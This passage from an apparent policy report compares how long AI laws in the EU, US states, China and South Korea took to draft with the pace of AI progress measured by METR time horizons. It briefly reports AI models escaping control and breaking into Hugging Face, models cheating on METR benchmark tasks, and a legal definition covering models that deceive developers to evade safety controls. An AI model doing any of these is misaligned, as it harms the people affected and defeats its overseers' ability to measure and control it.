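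The public release of ChatGPT is a natural starting point for the general-purpose duties because it has an exact date and clearly affected the Act's text. Starting from GPT-3 in June 2020 would lengthen the lag to application by almost two and a half years, to a little over five. Neither date makes much sense for the high-risk duties, because employers and banks were using software to rank people long before 2020. The table can therefore only give the time since the proposal for those duties.

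### Outdated, or open to change?

Verfassungsblog treats the missing rules for general-purpose models as evidence that the EU had a pacing problem before the Act was even law. The criticism fits the 2021 draft, which became outdated within two years on a point that turned out to be central. It fits the final Act less well, because negotiations were still open and legislators could add a chapter on general-purpose models without waiting for the Commission to prepare another bill.

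A faster procedure might have produced a worse result. At the 20-month average for EU laws agreed at first reading, the presidents would have signed the AI Act around 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The signed text might have included the Council's brief provision on general-purpose systems, but probably not the duties that negotiators worked out in 2023. The EU would then have needed a second law to add them. If that law had started in December 2022 and moved as fast as the Digital Services Act, which took 39 months from announcement to signing, it would have been signed in March 2026, 21 months after the actual AI Act. The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend a law much faster, but it mostly postponed or lightened duties, which companies resist less than new ones.

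This was largely luck. Nobody kept the negotiations open in case a new kind of AI came along, and if OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, legislators following the same slow procedure would have missed it. Since the political agreement in December 2023, the EU has had to keep the Act current by other means, which have worked unevenly. The experts finished the code of practice only ten weeks late, and legislators added the nudification ban within a year of the scandal. The threshold is unchanged, although changing it requires no new law.

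The high-risk duties, the oldest part of the Act, have the longest delay. The Commission proposed them in 2021 with software such as CV-sorting programs in mind, and they will begin to apply 6.6 years later, after about 3.1 years of drafting and 3.5 years of phase-in. The general-purpose duties came late in the negotiations and deal with faster-moving technology, but they began to apply more than two years earlier. They fall on a fairly small number of developers with a single supervisor, so the EU could start with a code of practice. The high-risk duties fall on companies in many industries and depend on technical standards and on authorities in 27 countries.

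## Frontier AI rules in the United States, China and elsewhere

The EU AI Act took 1,149 days from proposal to signing, California's frontier AI law took 265, and China's generative AI rules took 90. But drafting a rule quickly doesn't help much if it requires very little.

### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It passed the state Senate on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. Companies that rented out the computing power would have had to check who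 their customers were. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill went much further than the AI Act did on general-purpose models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill would impose strict rules on large models even when they performed basic tasks. He added that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

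Newsom also commissioned a report from outside experts, published in June 2025. By then Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July Wiener amended it to include safety duties, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report encouraged him to go ahead. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

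Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), they must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

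SB 53 leaves each developer to decide what its framework contains. Legislators acknowledged in the text that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory. This still helps, because a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework when a competitor gets ahead. But the maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

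Newsom objected in his veto message that the earlier bill left out small, specialised models. SB 53 leaves them out too, because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds the revenue test. It mainly changes the duties, dropping the shutdown requirement and the rules for computing providers. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer state bills.

### How a failed bill speeds up the next one

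LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, which makes the drafting time 265 days. It is 83 days if counted from the 8 July amendment that added the safety duties, and 600 days if counted from the introduction of SB 1047.

The failed bill made its successor easier to pass. By 2025 Wiener had a definition of a frontier model that legislators had already debated, knew which provisions companies would fight, and could cite an official report that existed only because of the veto. The 600 days are therefore the better measure of how long California took to agree on a law, while the 265 days show how quickly a bill can pass once most of the arguments are over.

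California will have to repeat that procedure to update the law. A state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### New York rewrites its bill

New York's legislature was even quicker. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates the proposal to 5 March 2025, and both houses had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by 12 June, 99 days later. The version they passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and its duties would have begun 90 days after signing.

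The RAISE Act did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December 2025, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. She signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026).

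The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start date from March 2026 to 1 January 2027. It also narrowed what developers must report. Under the earlier text, a model acting without a user's request could count as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report other incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, would have met the earlier definition much more easily.

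In some ways New York still goes further than California. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they must register with a new state office and pay its costs. That office can add reporting requirements without a new statute. The office had opened registration by November 2026, according to The Paypers.

### Illinois adds an audit

A bill's official history can be misleading, as the Illinois law shows. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a change to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) dates the first AI amendment, which replaced the whole text, to 11 May 2026. Both houses had passed the bill by 29 May, the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as Dougherty (2026)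 reported from the ceremony.

Drafting took 528 days if counted from the loan bill, which had nothing to do with AI, and 56 days if counted from the amendment. A fairer start is 3 February 2026, when the sponsor filed a separate bill with the same name (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, 2026), which gives 153 days.

Illinois copied most of its law's text from California and New York but added a requirement they had rejected, that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish the auditor's report with limited redactions. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, not whether its models are safe. Latham & Watkins'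 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a shortage of qualified auditors because few people know both auditing and AI safety, which is a good reason for the long phase-in.

All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three such models in May 2026, and about fifteen more between the EU's threshold and the states'. The true numbers are probably higher, since leading developers often do not publish how much computation they use.

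### Presidential orders

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines. The White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had completed all the 90-day tasks. Biden did not need a vote in Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute.

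President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and 448 days after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. Companies that had set up compliance teams for the order no longer needed them. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations survived because the states copied it into their statutes.

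The Trump administration generally opposed regulation of AI until April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered making developers submit their most capable models for review before release. CSIS reports that Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, made such review voluntary. Participating companies can give the government early access to a model, but they can legally release it without doing so.

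That same June the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. An administration can therefore impose a strict rule very quickly if an existing statute gives it the power, but otherwise it can do little more than ask for voluntary compliance.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress has spent much of its time on AI debating whether to block state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).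 In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws with a light-touch federal law.

Other proposals would create federal duties. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government testing programme before releasing their models. In October 2026, Politico published a draft that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

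By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. There are many federal documents on the subject, but Hung and colleagues found that most of those that mention a given AI risk cover it in no more than a few sentences.

CSIS argues that the states' experience could help Congress pass a federal law sooner, because it could start from rules that companies already follow. New York and Illinois have prepared for this by letting developers meet their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without creating similar duties, it would reopen a gap in regulation that the states had closed.

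### China's interim measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. It adopted the final Interim Measures with six other agencies on 10 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release and almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. These companies must keep illegal content out of their output, respect "core socialist values" and use lawfully obtained training data. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice this works like a licence. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to the general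 public until 31 August, after receiving approval. The quick rule kept the law from lagging behind the technology, but it delayed Chinese developers' releases.

China could move this quickly for several reasons. The regulator wrote the measures under existing statutes, so the legislature did not have to vote. The regulator had also already issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and could reuse the registry it had set up for them. Companies cannot ask a Chinese court to strike down such a rule, so the regulator did not have to write the long explanations that American agencies use to defend their rules in court.

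The public had one month to comment, and the consultation changed the rules. The final text exempts research and internal use, and requires companies to take "effective measures" to improve the accuracy of their training data rather than guarantee it. But the regulator did not have to answer objections, and companies had to guess what many of the terms meant. A technical document explaining how to test a model, with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, appeared only in February 2024, six months after the measures took effect.

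China is slower at some kinds of lawmaking than others. In 2023 its government planned to submit a comprehensive AI law to the legislature, but two years later it had not produced a draft.

### South Korea and the United Nations

South Korea's AI framework act covers much more than the American state laws. Companies must label AI-generated content and tell users when they are dealing with AI. Those that use AI in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and lending must manage its risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have additional safety duties. Enforcement is mild, because fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

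The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it applied from 22 January 2026. Drafting took about eight months, counted from the first bill of that parliamentary term in May 2024. But, as in California, this was a second attempt. Members of the previous parliament had proposed similar bills from July 2020 onwards, and all of them lapsed when its term ended. Drafting took four and a half years if counted from 2020.

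No binding global rule exists. On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That deadline looks optimistic given the UN's recent record. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly took eleven months to settle how it would work, even though the panel can only give advice. Countries could plausibly agree on a statement of principles within a year, but a treaty that binds the main AI powers would probably take much longer, because each government would also have to ratify it.

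### Are the quicker rules narrower?

The table rounds times to the nearest month and counts drafting as ending when a law is signed. The trigger is the event that most plausibly prompted the rule, and choosing it is partly a matter of judgement.

| Rule | Trigger | Drafting time | Phase-in time | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3 months | 1 month | Control content; pass an assessment before launch |
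| US Executive Order 14110 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | no public draft | 3 months for reporting | Report safety tests; revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 months, then vetoed | none | Prevent catastrophic harm; be able to shut models down |
| South Korea's framework act | Lapse of earlier bills, May 2024 | 8 months | 12 months | Label AI content; manage risks in sensitive uses |
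| California SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | 9 months | 3 months | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | 9 months | 12 months | As in California, with faster incident reports and registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | California and New York laws, 2025 | 5 months | 6 months; 18 for framework and audits | As in New York, with yearly independent audits |
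| US Executive Order 14409 | Mythos, April 2026 | no formal proposal; about 2 months from trigger | none | None; early access is voluntary |

The rules drafted fastest are not consistently weaker. Of the laws and measures in the table, China's and Illinois's took the least time to draft, yet China requires an assessment before launch and Illinois is the only American state to require audits. China could build on an existing algorithm registry, and Illinois could reuse text from two other states' laws. The sample is small, and the three state laws share so much wording that they hardly count as separate cases.

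Strict bills did not move more slowly through the American legislatures either. The California Assembly passed SB 1047 203 days after its introduction and the milder SB 53 after 248. New York's legislature passed the strict RAISE Act in 99 days. The governors then objected to both strict bills. California's vetoed SB 1047, and New York's had the RAISE Act rewritten. Comparing drafting times for successful laws would miss this, because the strict versions never took effect.

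The link between speed and breadth is stronger. The rules that were written quickly each deal with a limited problem, such as what chatbots tell the Chinese public or how a few large companies handle catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act covers everything from exam marking to frontier models and took over three years. South Korea's act is the only broad law that was drafted quickly, and it no longer looks like an exception if the drafting time is counted from the bills of 2020.

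## Legal lags compared with the speed of AI progress

The lags measured so far start from different kinds of events, such as a first flight, a website's launch or a governor's veto. In the table below, every lag starts when people outside the original team could first use the technology or copy the method. For general-purpose AI, that was June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. The figures in brackets are counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead.

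| Rule | Starting event | To first formal proposal | To main duties applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Commerce Act | First scheduled airline, January 1914 | 5 years 2 months | 13 years |
| NIH guidelines | Cloning, June 1973 | 1 year 1 month | 3 years |
| US Coordinated Framework | Cloning, June 1973 | 11 years 6 months | 13 years |
| EU directives on GMOs | Cloning, June 1973 | 14 years 11 months | 18 years 4 months |
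| UK fertilisation Act | First IVF birth, July 1978 | 11 years 4 months | 13 years 1 month |
| US children's privacy Act | Public web, August 1991 | 6 years 11 months | 8 years 8 months |
| EU e-Commerce Directive | Public web, August 1991 | 7 years 3 months | 10 years 5 months |
| EU Digital Services Act | Facebook, February 2004 | 16 years 10 months | 20 years |
| UK Online Safety Act | Facebook, February 2004 | 18 years 1 month | 21 years 5 months |
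| China's generative AI measures | GPT-3, June 2020 | 2 years 10 months (4 months) | 3 years 2 months (9 months) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | GPT-3, June 2020 | 2 years 6 months (6 days) | 5 years 2 months (2 years 8 months) |
| California SB 53 | GPT-3, June 2020 | 3 years 8 months (1 year 2 months) | 5 years 7 months (3 years 1 month) |

We count SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, as California's first proposal. For the EU, we count the national governments' position of December 2022, because the Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models.

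### Is AI law slow by historical standards?

The law has moved quickly on general-purpose models compared with older technologies. Excluding the NIH guidelines, the older rules took from almost nine to more than 21 years to apply. The three AI rules took three to six years, even counting from GPT-3, and most of the difference comes from shorter recognition time.

The result is the same when the lag is measured from mass use. The Digital Services Act began to apply in full 15 and a half years after Facebook reached 100 million users, while the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply two and a half years after ChatGPT reached that number.

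The lag is longer if counted from an earlier start. The current wave of neural networks dates from about 2012, when one of them won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The EU's duties for general-purpose models came about 13 years later, a lag as long as that of Britain's fertilisation Act. Both 2012 and 2020 are defensible start dates, because general-purpose models can be treated either as the latest version of an older technology or as a new one.

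The table also puts unequal duties side by side. The Air Commerce Act grounded unlicensed pilots, while SB 53 makes a company publish and follow a safety framework that it writes itself. The table leaves out the US Congress, which has passed no general law on frontier AI in the six and a half years since GPT-3. That is a long time, but Congress and the FTC took two years longer to bring children's privacy rules into force.

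*Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) made an early version of this comparison. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published principles for data protection in 1980 and for AI in 2019. Percy and colleagues judged that the EU was moving from principles to regulatory proposals about twice as fast for AI as it had for data protection. They wrote six months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so they could not know how long the later stages would take.

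Those stages have mostly proved them right. Data protection took ten years to get from principles to a Commission proposal, 15 to an adopted law, and 18 to the date when the duties applied. AI took two years to get to a proposal and five to an adopted law, and the time from principles to the date when the duties apply is about six years for general-purpose models and eight or nine for high-risk AI. So AI was five times as fast at the first stage, but only twice as fast over the whole period for the high-risk duties. The phase-in for listed high-risk uses is three and a half years, longer than the three years that the data protection directive allowed.

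The OECD dates are convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Percy and colleagues mention a review that found 84 sets of AI principles, the earliest of which dates from 2011 and deals with robots. Counting from 2011, the EU took ten years to propose an AI law, no faster than it was on data protection. But a consistent comparison would also start data protection earlier. The German state of Hesse had a data protection law in 1970, which makes that lag 20 years, again twice the lag for AI.

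### From months to doublings

Defenders of the pacing problem can accept all of this and reply that AI also changes faster than aircraft or websites did. To test that, one has to convert calendar time into technical change. If some measure of ability doubles every d months, then a lag of L months contains

number of doublings = L / d

and the measure grows over that time by a factor of

growth = 2^(L/d)

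The measure that people use most for this is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Long tasks are usually harder, so the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

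chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and H is the horizon. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they can do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

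METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and got almost the same long-run figure, 196 days. But its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing figures from The Information, that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

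The next table applies three doubling times to some of the legal steps already measured. The growth factor is in brackets.

| Legal step | Length | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting China's measures | 3 months | 0.4 (1.3) | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.8 (1.8) |
| Drafting California's SB 53 | 8.7 months | 1.2 (2.4) | 2.2 (4.5) | 2.4 (5.3) |
| Average EU law agreed at first reading | 20 months | 2.9 (7) | 5 (32) | 5.6 (47) |
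| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 5.6 (48) | 9.8 (860) | 10.8 (1,800) |

The seven-month column suits the AI Act best, because the Act passed through the EU's institutions between 2021 and 2024. The length of tasks that AI could complete grew roughly 50-fold over that time. The shorter doubling times matter more for a law proposed today. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an EU law that takes the average time to pass would span as many doublings as the AI Act did at seven months. Legislators would have to work about twice as fast as they did on the AI Act to face the same amount of change.

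Extrapolating the current rate over long periods gives absurd results. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, took 93 months on average to write a standard. At the current rate, that is almost 26 doublings, which would lengthen a task of one working week to more than a million working years. Nobody knows what a task of that length would be, or whether it would be harder than a task of a thousand years.

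### How far to trust the doublings

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts where people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant error of this kind does not affect the calculation above, which depends only on the rate.

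However, the longest horizons have become difficult to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks METR was using in mid-2026 took people 16 hours or more. Models also sometimes cheat. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR regarded neither number as robust. It has since added longer tasks.

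A deeper problem is that one doubling may be much harder than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy stretch in about 2023 and 2024, so some of the doublings during the AI Act's negotiation probably represent less progress than the number suggests. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader point that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has equal steps.

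Tasks in a test are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, for tasks they complete 80% of the time. The figure Naam derived from OpenAI's data on its own researchers' requests was 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes. This real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison is harsh because, as Naam acknowledges, researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. But impossible requests would have to be very common to explain a gap that large.

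Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure harm or how badly the law fits. If a model's horizon rises from one hour to eight, its developer faces the same defamation law as before, but if the model also becomes able to break into a hospital's network without help, prosecutors face the question of intent that the American hacking law leaves open. Legislators would want to know when a model gains such an ability, and they can't learn that from the number of doublings. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards it has, and whether hospitals use similar models to find their weaknesses first.

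### Rules aimed at one technical approach

Some laws go out of date because developers change their methods. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *A Moving Target* (2025) that the EU has repeatedly designed rules around the current technical approach, which then changed. The EU made its first correction when it added general-purpose models to the AI Act at a late stage. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, which the Act's threshold for training computation does not count. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model of this type, six weeks after the Act entered into force.

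Leicht doubts that outside observers could have predicted this. The same chips are used to train AI models and to run them, so tracking who buys them reveals little. Waiting for effects on jobs or economic growth is safer if change is gradual, but a new method can suddenly improve AI capabilities before any effects appear in the statistics.

Leicht considers two designs for laws that might cope with fast AI progress. The first is to write duties that hold under any technical approach, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting on safety. Leicht supports these but thinks they are too modest for the problem, and that politicians have little reason to champion small measures against a danger they describe as enormous. The second design is a law whose duties start only when AI reaches a stated level of ability, which requires a reliable test. If the test is vague, companies cannot tell whether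 the law covers them, and if it is precise, a developer could train a model to score just below the line. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the worry about tests, since the result depended on how one counted cheating.

Leicht concluded that nobody knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively, but also opposed a ban on state laws. American states have since gone partly down the first path. The duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would make sense for almost any kind of AI. The laws' scope is more fragile, because a developer that built an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation could fall below the threshold in both.

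### A transition inside one legislative cycle

Governments have usually taken years to respond to a new technology, often several election cycles. That lag is more alarming if AI takes over most AI research, because each generation of models would help build the next and progress could speed up a great deal. AI might then go from assisting researchers to surpassing people at nearly everything in five years or less. Five years may seem gradual to an engineer, but if a legislature needs a decade to act, the change could be over before any law written for it takes effect. This is especially likely if nothing goes visibly wrong along the way, since scandals have prompted so many of the laws in the table.

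A small calculation shows why automated research matters so much here. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is

3.6 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) months

which never exceeds 36 months, however large n becomes. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into less time than the EU took to get the AI Act from proposal to entry into force. Nothing real grows without limit, so a shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that cannot be hurried, would slow the process at some point. People who accept the argument and people who reject it mostly disagree about when.

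The best recent evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that AI abilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

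Within days, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the current speed-up had a chance below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

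These forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they rely heavily on the same redacted report. A model that gave a 4% chance to what then happened may also need more changes than a new starting value. Lifland and colleagues say they have not yet worked out why it was wrong.

The premise about governments is also too strong. Passing a new statute is slow, but officials who already have the legal power can act within weeks. After US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, the SEC took five weeks to introduce trading pauses for individual stocks. The American restrictions on Mythos and Fable in June 2026 also relied on existing powers. So governments could still act during a fast transition, but they would have to rely on the powers they had when it began.

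### The diffusion reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think law has to keep up with the adoption of AI rather than with technical progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. A new method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff. On this view, a benchmark score that doubles every few months is a poor guide to how much time lawmakers have.

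Kapoor and Narayanan restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI could transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the technology. AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives them some support in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), where he writes that AI products are still marginal for most people and that the AI revolution may take a century.

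The reply works well for harms that need wide use. Biased hiring software does most of its damage once thousands of employers have bought it, so lawmakers have roughly as long as employers take to adopt it. The reply works badly for harms that need only one model or one user, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, which didn't depend on anyone adopting them first. For the risks that the EU's code of practice singles out, such as loss of control and help with biological weapons, the pace of AI capabilities is a better measure of how long lawmakers have than the pace of adoption.

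In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July conference talk, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He added that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether automated research will cause a discontinuity, and how much harm could follow before the rest of society changes.

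### Current evidence and forecasts

OpenAI's data on its own research show that its AI agents are improving quickly but very unevenly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed on 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

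OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher. OpenAI also warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably be slower than these figures suggest.

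Judgement may be one of the bottlenecks. METR's November update included tasks without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, which do not include choosing a promising research direction. If this weakness lasts, people will remain the slowest part of AI research and doubling times will stop getting shorter. It may not last, since AI was also poor at long programming tasks only a few years ago.

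An older but much larger survey points to a slower transition than Lifland and colleagues expect. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines working without help would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers answered three years before METR's report on Anthropic, so some of them would probably give earlier dates now. Their milestone also includes physical work, so it is harder to reach than the automation of white-collar jobs. These differences account for some of the gap between the forecasts, but the gap is almost two decades.

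The two forecasts give lawmakers very different amounts of time. If the Commission proposed a new AI law this month and it moved at the average speed for laws agreed at first reading, the EU would sign it in August 2028, and companies would get further time to comply. On the timetable of Lifland and colleagues, AI would already have taken over AI research by then. If the survey's date is right, the EU could pass a dozen such laws one after another before that happened, each correcting the last.

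## Whether earlier or faster rules do better

A government that regulates earlier usually knows less, so an earlier rule isn't always better. Economists have modelled when acting early is still worthwhile. Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed easing this trade-off by writing rules faster or making them easier to change.

### When waiting pays

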